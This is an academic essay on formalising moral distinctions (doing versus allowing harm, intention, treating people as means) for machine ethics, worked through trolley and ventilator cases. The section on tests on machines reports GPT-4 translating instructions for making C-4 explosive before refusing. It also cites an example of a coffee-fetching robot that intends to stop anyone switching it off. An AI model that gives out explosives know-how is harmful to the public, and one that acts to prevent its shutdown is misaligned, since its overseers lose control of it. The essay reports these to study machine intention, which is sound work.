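Woollard's procedure develops Foot's idea of a sequence. The modeller lists the facts that connect the agent's behaviour to the harm and marks which are *substantial*, meaning suitable to be part of a sequence. Positive facts, such as that the van rolled downhill, are substantial, while negative facts, such as that no rock was in its path, are normally background conditions. An agent whose behaviour contributes to the harm only through a background condition allows the harm. But the absence of a barrier counts as part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim.

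Woollard tests this with a case in which Bob has a poisonous snakebite and must drive to hospital. The only available car is parked where it will stop a boulder from hitting Victor. By driving away, Bob allows harm if the car is his but does harm if it is Victor's.

Blair (2015), reviewing Woollard's later book in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains that for Woollard, removing a barrier also counts as doing harm if its owner has authorised its use to protect the victim, or if the victim has a claim to it that isn't based on need. The intruder therefore does harm by switching off the hospital's ventilator. The doctor who switches it off allows harm if the hospital is entitled to withdraw it, but she would be doing harm if the patient had bought it.

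The book also treats negative facts as substantial when they are contrary to what people normally take for granted. Woollard uses this to explain the cases of the absent actor and of a killer who removes all the oxygen from a room. Blair objects that in a war zone where bombs regularly consume the oxygen, its absence would no longer be surprising, so the analysis would imply that a bomber who suffocated people there merely allowed their deaths. The analysis therefore has the same problems with normality that arose for causation by omission.

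### The results

| Analysis | Main input | Push | Rolling | Doctor | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot, usual reading | agent's relation to the harmful sequence | doing | allowing | allowing | allowing |
| Quinn | whether the most direct contribution is an action | doing | allowing | doing | doing |
| Agent never existed | what would have happened | doing | allowing | allowing, because she connected him | doing |
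| Agent could not act | what would have happened | doing | allowing | doing | doing |
| Bennett | proportion of possible movements | doing | allowing | doing | doing |
| McMahan | who provided the barrier, and whether it needs more from them | doing | allowing | allowing | doing |
| Woollard | substantial facts, and whose barrier it was | doing | allowing | allowing | doing |

Some philosophers treat removing a barrier to harm as a third category, enabling harm, separate from doing and allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, for instance, hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. Putting both Doctor and Intruder in this third category still does not explain the difference between them.

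A program also has to be told which moment to classify. Suppose a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the man who will drink from it that afternoon. Poisoning the tea is doing harm, but most of the ways she could move at noon would leave him to die, so Bennett's test classifies her silence then as allowing harm. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that her silence is neither an ordinary doing nor an ordinary allowing. She should warn the man even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver a warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea.

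### Ownership as a social fact

The analyses agree about the van but not the ventilator. Let *Off* be 1 if someone presses the switch and *Dead* be 1 if the patient dies. In both Doctor and Intruder, *Dead* = *Off*. The doctor and the intruder can even make the same movement with the same finger. McMahan and Woollard distinguish the cases by adding information about who provided or owns the machine.

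Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue that McMahan's way of classifying withdrawals of aid relies on moral information. McMahan says that aid is not self-sustaining if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". Persson and Savulescu take these to be resources that the provider may rightfully use. They suspect that McMahan classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. If so, the classification cannot also explain why those withdrawals are permissible.

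Under Persson and Savulescu's alternative, which does not refer to ownership, you let something happen if it will happen unless you change something, you know you can prevent it, you decide not to, and it happens because of that decision. By this test, the doctor causes the patient's death just as the intruder does. Removing Bland's feeding tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty bag of nutrition would have let him die. A mother who does not feed her baby lets it die. Persson and Savulescu accept these results because they think the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral weight, and that a withdrawal is therefore not wrong just because it counts as killing.

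Woollard accepts that her analysis relies partly on normative claims. She thinks the distinction turns on whether someone intrudes on what belongs to another person, so she expects it to depend on what belongs to whom. Ordinary judgements about doing and allowing may also depend on moral views. In experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, how people morally judged behaviour affected whether they classified it as doing or allowing. In the Bland case, counsel told the judges that legal causation introduces "a normative or prescriptive element".

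One reply is that ownership is a social fact. Anyone can check a receipt or a land register without deciding whether the owner deserves the property. A program could record that the hospital owns the ventilator, just as it records the ventilator's weight.

But property law can be unjust. Suppose a law makes everything a wife buys her husband's property, as the common law of England once largely did. A woman who cannot breathe unaided has bought a ventilator with her own wages, and her husband switches it off because he wants to sell it. If legal title determines ownership, the ventilator is his, and on McMahan's and Woollard's analyses he merely allows her to die. If the law had been changed the day before to let her own the ventilator, the same act would have counted as doing harm.

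A defender of the social-fact reading could accept this result and say that the husband wrongs his wife by allowing her death. But the doctrine holds that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, so an unjust law would give him a moral advantage. Replacing law with social custom does not help, since a community's customs may be just as unfair to her. The defender could count only just property rules, but deciding which rules are just requires a moral judgement. Woollard already treats belonging as a moral concept, and says that a borrowed or rented car can belong to someone in the relevant sense without being legally theirs.

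A program could keep the two questions apart by using a test like Persson and Savulescu's to classify the conduct and considering ownership only in the rule for permissibility. The doctor and the husband would both cause a death, and the rule would have to include the reason why only the doctor may do so. But the program would classify doctors as killing whenever they withdraw life support, and many doctors and judges would reject that classification.

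### The moral weight of the distinction

James Rachels argues that the distinction has no moral weight in itself. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. *Killing and Starving to Death* applies this conclusion to people who could give money for famine relief but do not.

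Scott Hill replies that Rachels's cases are not matched, because Jones could have chosen either to kill or to let die, while Smith could not have merely let his cousin die. Kagan rejects the inference, since a factor can matter in some contexts without making a difference in every pair of cases. Bennett agrees with Rachels's conclusion but not with the method. He points out that if two men each spend hours torturing someone, and one also makes a false promise to his assistant, nobody would notice much moral difference between them, though making false promises is wrong.

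Quinn's reply is the most direct. The doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify harm, and Smith and Jones have no justification at all. Quinn compares the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep other citizens out. It takes less to justify a police entry, but an unjustified police entry is no better than an unjustified entry by a neighbour.

This leaves the question of why doing harm should need more justification than allowing it. Quinn argues that if others were allowed to injure or kill a person whenever they would gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that this does not explain why the protection should be against harm that others do rather than harm they allow. Woollard answers that a person's body belongs to him only if others may not damage it and he need not always make it available to them.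 The doctrine provides both protections. Frances Kamm notes that arguments based on the victim's status apply to harm caused by machines such as self-driving cars, while those based on the agent's point of view may not.

Bennett thinks that his own line could not matter morally, since an agent is no less to blame for a disaster just because most of the alternatives would also have led to it. He thinks much of the apparent difference arises because it is usually easier to avoid doing a particular thing than to do it. Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, argues that the line matters indirectly. People cannot consider every foreseeable effect of their plans, but they can relatively easily notice harm that will occur only if they go ahead. People who do harm as a side effect have therefore usually failed to think carefully enough, which is less often true of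 people who allow it. This gives no reason to treat doing and allowing harm differently once the agent has noticed both. McMahan also has doubts, because he finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of a life.

In Switch, pulling the lever does harm to one person and leaving it alone allows harm to five. Most people approve of pulling it, but they may still give weight to the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because saving four more lives could outweigh it. Kamm supports this with a case that has five people on each track. If doing and allowing harm were equivalent, it would not matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but she thinks turning it would clearly be wrong. The distinction does not explain why people judge Footbridge more harshly than Switch, because pushing the man also does harm to one person to save five.

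## Intention: telling means and ends from side effects

The bystander in Footbridge needs the trolley to hit the large man, because nothing else will stop it. In Switch, the bystander knows that the trolley will hit the lone worker but does not need it to. Under the doctrine of double effect this difference can matter morally, so a program that applies the doctrine has to work out what an agent intends. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), there is still no consensus on a formal definition of intention, and a well-known textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

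### Plans, acts and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A woman who intends on Monday to visit her brother on Saturday has an intention for the future. When she boards a train on Saturday, she acts with the intention of reaching his town. She also boards it intentionally, unlike someone the crowd pushes through the door.

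The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions for the future have three roles in planning. If the woman intends to visit her brother, she has to work out how to get there. She has to avoid plans that conflict with the visit, such as working on Saturday. She also keeps track of whether she is succeeding, and will look for a bus if the train does not run. Someone who merely wishes to see her brother does not have to do any of this.

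These roles help to separate means from side effects. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman's comparison of two bombers. Terror Bomber attacks a school to kill the children there and so weaken the enemy, while Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant and expects the explosion to kill the same children. Suppose each considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children before the attack. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would defeat his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason, which suggests that he does not intend the deaths.

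Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, put Bratman's three roles into a logic with operators for beliefs and goals. They describe intention as choice with commitment. An agent who intends an outcome has a *persistent goal*, meaning that she believes the outcome does not yet hold, wants it to hold, and keeps wanting it until she believes that it holds, that it is impossible, or that her reason for wanting it has gone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that this logic cannot represent an agent's utilities or express counterfactuals, and base their own definitions on both.

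Under the first definition, an agent intended an act if she performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis had no reason to think that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him, so he did not intend to run him over. In other cases, the result depends on which options the modeller lists. Someone who obeys an order at gunpoint intends to obey if refusing and being shot is listed as an option, but not if obeying is the only option listed.

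### Securing the outcome in advance

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending an outcome uses a counterfactual test. Suppose the outcome were certain to happen anyway. If the agent would then have no reason to prefer her action to some alternative, she acted to bring about that outcome.

The test uses the agent's beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and her utilities. It also needs a *reference set*, which contains the alternatives to compare with the act. For an act *a* and a set of variables *O*, the steps are:

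1. Calculate the expected utility of *a*, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Fix the variables in *O* at the values they would have if the agent did *a*.
3. With those values fixed, calculate the expected utility of each alternative in the reference set.
4. Check that the best alternative is now at least as good as *a*.
5. Check that fixing only some of the variables in *O* would not have been enough for step 4.

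If *O* passes both checks, the agent intends to affect every variable in it. In symbols, step 4 requires that

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′ with *O* fixed as under *a*), for *a*′ in REF(*a*)

where EU is expected utility and REF(*a*) is the reference set. Step 5 is the *minimality condition*.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending to affect a variable from intending a particular outcome. A surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer, who will either recover or die on the table. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient survives, but she does not intend both results. Under their definition, the intended outcome is the one the agent would most like among those she considers possible, which here is recovery. They concede that if the operation had only a 30% chance of success, it would be more natural to say that the surgeon hopes to cure the patient than that she intends to.

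### The calculation for Switch and Loop

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state results for Switch and Loop without giving figures. The figures below are a new illustration, in which each death has a utility of −1. Pulling the lever has a utility of −1 in every row, because one person dies. The only alternative is to do nothing.

| Case | Fixed in advance | If the bystander does nothing | Utility | At least as good as pulling? |
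|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | nothing | five die | −5 | no |
| Switch | the five survive | nobody dies | 0 | yes |
| Switch | the worker dies | six die | −6 | no |
| Loop, one variable | the trolley hits and kills the man | one dies | −1 | yes |
| Loop, two variables | the trolley hits the man | one dies | −1 | yes |
| Loop, two variables | the man dies | six die | −6 | no |

In Switch, the bystander intends the survival of the five but not the death of the worker. This result depends on the minimality condition. If we fix both the five's survival and the worker's death, doing nothing is worth −1, which is as good as pulling, so the set containing both outcomes passes step 4. Without the minimality condition, the worker's death would count as intended because it belongs to that set. The condition excludes it because fixing the five's survival alone is enough to pass step 4.

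The figures for Loop show why the bystander intends the death only if one variable represents both the death and the collision. Fixing that variable stops the trolley, but fixing the death alone does not, because the trolley would still hit the five if the man somehow died without being hit. Footbridge has the same equations, so whether the person who pushes the large man intends to kill him also depends on the choice of variables.

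Some intended outcomes can be identified only in combination. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner change the trolley case so that the person on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. If the bystander does nothing, fifteen people die. Fixing the survival of the five reduces this to ten deaths, and fixing the death of the would-be bomber reduces it to six. Both are still worse than pulling the lever, which results in one death. Fixing both outcomes makes doing nothing as good as pulling the lever, so the bystander who pulls it intends both to save the five and to kill the bomber.

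Adding a variable can also create an intention. A student studies for an exam. Good grades are worth 10 to her, the job they will bring is worth another 10, and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If we fix the job, not studying is worth only 10. If we fix the grades, the job follows and not studying is worth 20. By the definition, she intends to get good grades but not the job, although she wants both equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. Not studying is then worth 20 if we fix both the accomplishment and the job, but fixing either alone is not enough, so she now intends to get the job as well.

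### The choice of alternatives

With only two options, the reference set has to contain the one that the agent rejected, but with three or more, the modeller can choose which alternatives to include. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take another that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not work. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2 and working −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

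If the reference set contains only not working, fixing the money is worth 5 and fixing his girlfriend's good opinion is worth 3. Only fixing both, which is worth 8, is enough, so he intends both. If the reference set contains only the other job, fixing his girlfriend's good opinion makes that job worth 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9. He intends only to impress her, because the other job would also have earned him the money.

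The modeller could avoid the choice by always including every alternative, but this sometimes gives odd results. Suppose a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, another would support two schools and five clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the five schools were already secure, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 and he would switch to it, so he would count as intending to support only the schools. Comparing his choice with doing nothing gives the more plausible result that he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

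Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the reference set to include what society regards as the moral choice. For example, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He assigns a utility of 10 to each life saved, −10.5 to ruining the shoes and −1 to carrying out a rescue. He saves George, because that gives a total of 9, while saving Tom and Jim gives 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, but compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes, because he would have saved the two men if the shoes were safe.

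The second description seems more accurate and is much less flattering, but the modeller reaches it by deciding that saving two people was the moral choice. This way of choosing the reference set may not be descriptive, unlike the inputs for the agent's beliefs and preferences.

### The closeness problem

The two models of Loop are a formal version of what philosophers call the problem of closeness. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot describes potholers trapped behind a large man who is stuck in the mouth of a cave. Floodwater is rising, and they can escape only by blowing him out with dynamite. Foot thinks it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they intend only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresee his death, because the death is too close to what they are aiming at. But she admits that it is difficult to say how close an effect must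 be to count as intended.

The problem also affects the standard example of an intended killing. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reports Bennett's argument that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards. In a causal model with one variable for seeming dead and another for being dead, the enemy's surrender depends only on the first. Fixing the variable for being dead gives the bomber no reason to stay at home, so he does not intend the deaths.

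A test from legal philosophy gives the same result. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes the proposal that agents intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. The bomber would not consider his raid a failure if the enemy surrendered and the civilians turned out to be alive.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him. The choice of variables then depends on the agent's psychology. A bomber who could draw Bennett's distinction would not intend to kill anyone, while a colleague on the same raid who could not draw it would. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* calls the first kind of bomber "sophisticated", but it is hard to believe that this sophistication should count in his favour.

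FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, describes two strategies for handling the problem. One is to explain why the bomber cannot intend the bombing without also intending the deaths. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, argues that the content of an intention depends on people's shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Blowing a man to pieces counts as killing him, even if the potholers tell themselves otherwise. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, also appeals to the commonsense concept of intention. A program could follow this approach if someone gave it a list of which descriptions go together, but it could not get that list from the causal model.

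The list might also include more than defenders of double effect want. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only defence against a potentially lethal attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas can say that she intends only to incapacitate the attacker and that his death is a side effect. But if the terror bomber intends to kill civilians as a means of making them appear dead, then by the same reasoning she may intend to kill the attacker as a means of incapacitating him.

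The other strategy, from Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), is to ask whether the agent intends to affect someone in a way that will in fact harm them, rather than whether the agent intends the harm itself. In the Loop trolley case, the bystander deliberately involves the man in a collision because the collision is useful, and the man dies from it. Quinn calls this *direct agency*, and it counts as direct whether or not the death has a variable of its own. In Switch, the bystander has no purpose that involves the lone worker, so the agency is indirect. A program could apply the idea by calculating which variables the agent intends to affect, then checking whether any of them describes something that happens to a patient and causes that patient's harm.

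Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's account of direct agency includes too much. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but would feel awkward with Sam there. Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse, and Sam drives off to hear it. On the way, a drunk driver crashes into Sam and kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result. Jack therefore meets Quinn's conditions for direct agency in causing a death, but nobody would compare him to a terror bomber.

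Quinn could reply that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of the plan that served the agent's purpose. Jack's purpose was served by Sam's absence from the library, but Sam was killed by his drive to the coffeehouse. Fischer and colleagues point out that the same reply excuses the terror bomber, because his purpose was served by the civilians appearing dead, but they were killed by the bombs. This brings back the problem of closeness. The traditional doctrine requires that the agent foresee the harm. That requirement would excuse Jack but not the bomber, though Quinn's wording does not include it.

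Quinn's account poses another problem for calculating intention from facts, because a program would need information about who has which rights. According to Fischer and colleagues, Quinn applies the account only where the agent violates someone's moral right. Otherwise, a commander who orders troops into a justified battle would count as a direct agent of their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* adds that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades is a direct agent of his own death, although defenders of the traditional doctrine regard that death as a side effect. It concludes that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged.

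### A repaired definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the test of securing an outcome in advance, but find two faults in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner move from a variable to a particular outcome. That step can imply that an agent intends something it cannot influence, or that it does not intend the thing it acted to bring about.

Their example is an app that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the viewer is awake on 80% of evenings and watches only if the app recommends something she likes, in which case the app scores 1. On the other 20%, she falls asleep with the app running, and it scores 2 whatever it recommends. The app's average score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 with good recommendations and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 with bad ones.

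If what the viewer does is held fixed, bad recommendations are as valuable as good ones, so the app intends to affect what she does. The earlier definition then takes the intended outcome to be the best one that the app considers possible, which is that she falls asleep. It implies that the app intends her to sleep, which the app cannot influence, and does not intend her to watch.

Ward and colleagues' solution is to secure an outcome only in some *settings*, where a setting is one way in which everything outside the agent's control might turn out. If we secure the viewer's watching on the evenings when she is awake, bad recommendations are also worth 1.2. If we secure only what happens when she is asleep, they are still worth 0.4. The app therefore intends her to watch on the evenings when she is awake, and intends nothing about the others. In full, an agent intends to cause an outcome in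 a setting if:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, and the setting to a set of settings in which the agent's policy produces those outcomes.
2. If those outcomes were guaranteed in those settings, another policy would be just as good for the agent.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would have this effect.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something that it believes it cannot affect. Their definition of intention also covers necessary means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off first, because it could skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed.

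The definition covers only what lawyers call *direct* intent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under the definition, he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The legal scholar Hal Ashton proposed seven requirements for a definition of intent suitable for algorithms. One is that near-certain side effects can be *indirectly* intended, so someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance intends murder. Ward and colleagues' definition meets the other six requirements but not this one.

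The repair does not solve the closeness problem. Loop involves no chance, so there is only one setting and the results are the same as before. If the death has its own variable, the bystander still does not intend it.

### Tests on machines

Researchers rarely know what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. A system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would lead the system to change its policy. As in the first definition, the sets of outcomes and settings must be minimal. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system always does what is best for its goals, however its surroundings change, and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

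Ward and colleagues apply the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Obtaining the coin made no difference to its policy, so it had not intended to get it. Agents trained with coins in many different places collected the coin wherever it was and no longer headed for the end of the level, so they had intended to get it. Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes, so strictly the first result shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the agent's policy.

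They then tried the definition on the language model GPT-4. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 advised him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin unless he was allergic. They take this as evidence that it had intended to make him seek help. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple".

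A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. GPT-4 behaved differently once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the definition implies that it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the extra sentence shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. The exchange fits both explanations, but the definition gives the wrong answer under the first and may give the right one under the second.

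A sentence added to a prompt to secure an outcome may also change what the model believes, what it is trying to do, or how it reads the rest of the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an idea of how large such effects can be. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and inserted a sentence asserting that its second choice of action was correct. In the cases they analysed, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. These rates may not apply to Ward and colleagues' sentences, which stated a fact rather than recommending an action. Even so, a changed answer is weak evidence of intention unless researchers also test comparable sentences that do not secure the outcome, as Ward and colleagues did with "apple".

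Ward and colleagues also had to judge by eye whether an answer had meaningfully changed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a finer measure, keeping the response the same and comparing the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text under the original and altered prompts. This can reveal effects the model does not put into words, but it does not show whether an effect comes from a changed goal or a changed belief.

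Other recent work uses the concept of intention for oversight. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to design, so that an outcome is intentional if producing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose rating a system from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence) and averaging the scores. They have not yet tried this on real systems. The average would measure how much a system behaves like an intending agent in general, so it could not show whether a particular harm was a means or a side effect.

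### Intending every consequence

Logics of intention can also misclassify side effects as intended. In the standard approach, an agent intends that φ if φ is true in every possible world in which the agent's intention is fulfilled. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent intends ψ too. In Switch, suppose that the bystander's intention is fulfilled only in worlds where pulling the lever saves the five. The lone worker dies in all of these worlds, so the logic implies that the bystander intends his death.

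Cohen and Levesque give the example of a patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled and knows that it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. Their theory can explain this by her lack of commitment to the pain. She would stop expecting or accepting it as soon as she learned of a painless method, so it is not a persistent goal.

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a logic of intention must let an agent intend a proposition without intending everything it entails, and even without intending an *equivalent* proposition, one that is true in exactly the same worlds. For example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He agrees to the treatment, intending to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth. He does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, though he knows the two are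 equivalent. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the difference by control, since the patient can improve his chances but can do nothing about the remaining risk.

An earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein came close to solving the problem. They hold that people intend things only relative to a *decision problem*, a question about what to do. They represent this question by dividing all possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. An agent can intend a proposition only if its subject matter fits this division, so a side effect that cuts across the groups is not intended, even if the agent foresees it.

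But propositions that are true in the same worlds correspond to the same group of worlds, so a theory that uses only these groups cannot separate them. Khaitovich and Özgün describe a railway clerk with 48 tickets, one for each hourly train from each of two platforms. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), and the clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over the ticket for that train, but has no intention about the platform or the time, which do not matter to the task. The 48 trains divide the worlds in the same way as the 48 combinations of platform and time, so under Beddor and Goldstein's theory the clerk also has an intention about the platform and the time.

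Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects, with no worlds inside them. A function *s* assigns to each sentence the problems that it would at least partly solve. An agent intends that φ if and only if:

1. φ is true in every world in which the agent's intention is fulfilled.
2. The agent's current decision problem is in *s*(φ).

Because *s* applies to sentences, it can assign different sets to two equivalent sentences. In the simplest case, there is a single world in which *p* and *q* are both true. If the agent's decision problem is in *s*(*p*) but not in *s*(*q*), the agent intends *p* and does not intend *q*. A logic that allows such distinctions is called *hyperintensional*.

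The logic still requires that an agent who intends φ does not also intend its negation, and that an agent who intends φ and intends ψ intends both together. A restricted form of closure also holds. If an agent intends φ, φ necessarily leads to ψ, and ψ is at least a partial solution to the agent's problem, then the agent intends ψ.

For Switch, the modeller can list the problem of how to save the five under "the five survive" and not under "the worker dies", so that the bystander intends only the first. But the modeller supplies the function *s*, which here largely determines what counts as a means and what counts as a side effect. In Loop, the modeller would have to decide whether "the man dies" helps to solve the problem or whether only "the trolley hits the man" does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also leaves the modeller to decide whether to separate the collision from the death,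 but it then calculates which of them the bystander intends.

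## Treating someone as a means, and merely as a means

In Footbridge, the bystander needs the trolley to hit the large man, and many people would say that pushing him *uses* him. Immanuel Kant based a moral principle on this objection in 1785. His formula of humanity requires people to use the humanity in every person, including themselves, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kleingeld (2020) explains in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of one's inclinations.

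The formula allows people to use one another in some ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips, and neither does anything wrong. The word "merely" picks out the wrongful cases, but Kant says little about how to recognise them. His main example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant says that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way, or share the end of the action. Most modern accounts of treating someone merely as a means start from that remark.

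People can also violate the formula without using anyone. Someone who refuses to help a stranger in need does not use the stranger, but does fail to treat him as an end. A test for mere use therefore covers only part of what the formula requires.

### Lindner and Bentzen's model

Lindner and Bentzen turn the formula into a rule about causes and goals: whoever an action treats as a means must also be one of its ends. The modeller fills in eight parts, shown here for Switch, where person 6 is the lone worker:

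| Part of the model | What it contains | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | what the agent can do | *pull* |
| Background facts | conditions outside the agent's control | none |
| Consequences | what may result | *survive1* to *survive6* |
| Equations | how each consequence depends on the other variables | *survive1* to *survive5* := *pull*; *survive6* := not *pull* |
| Goals | the consequences each action aims at | for *pull*: *survive1* to *survive5* |
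| Patients | the people who count morally | person 1 to person 6 |
| "Affects" relation | which events are good (+) or bad (−) for whom | *survive1* is + for person 1, not *survive1* is − for person 1, and so on |
| Situations | which actions and background facts are true | *pull* is true |

Causes are but-for causes, so every event that happens also causes itself.

An action treats a patient as an *end* if:

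1. At least one of its goals is good for the patient.
2. None of its goals is bad for the patient.

There are two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under Reading 1, an action *a* treats a patient *p* as a means if there is some event *v*, which may be the action itself, such that:

1. *a* causes *v*.
2. *v* affects *p*, for good or ill.
3. *v* causes one of the goals of *a*.

Reading 2 drops the third condition, so it covers everyone whom the action or its consequences affect. Lindner and Bentzen think that Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, and that Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian ethics. With either reading, the rule is:

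*a* is permissible if and only if, for every patient *p*, Means(*p*) → End(*p*)

### Switch and Footbridge under both readings

Reading 2 forbids pulling the lever in Switch because the lone worker's death affects him and none of the bystander's goals is good for him. Reading 1 permits it because his death causes none of those goals. If an intervention kept him alive while the lever stayed pulled, the five would still survive. Each of the five counts as a means, since their survival is a goal and every event causes itself, but they are also ends.

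Lindner and Bentzen do not model Footbridge, but the equations given earlier for that case carry over:

*hit* := *push*

*dead* := *hit*

*stop* := *hit*

*survive1* to *survive5* := *stop*

The modeller still has to decide which of these events affect the large man. If only his death does, he is not a means under Reading 1, because the five would survive even if he lived through the collision. If the collision also affects him, he is a means, and pushing him is impermissible. The problem of closeness therefore also arises for the "affects" relation.

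The relation can also contain the action itself. Lindner and Bentzen record that Bob's suicide affects Bob and that borrowing money affects the lender. They have no such entry for pulling the lever, although it would be natural to say that pulling it affects the man it kills. Their paper does not consider what happens if someone adds the entry "*pull* is − for person 6", but the result follows from their definitions:

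1. *pull* causes *pull*, because every event that happens causes itself.
2. *pull* affects person 6, by the new entry.
3. *pull* causes *survive1*, which is a goal.

The lone worker is now a means under Reading 1, and pulling the lever is impermissible. One extra entry has reversed the verdict, although the trolley takes the same route and the same person dies. The same method gives these results for both cases:

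| Events that affect the one person | Switch, Reading 1 | Footbridge, Reading 1 | Both cases, Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His death | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| His death and the collision | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| His death, the collision and the action | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |

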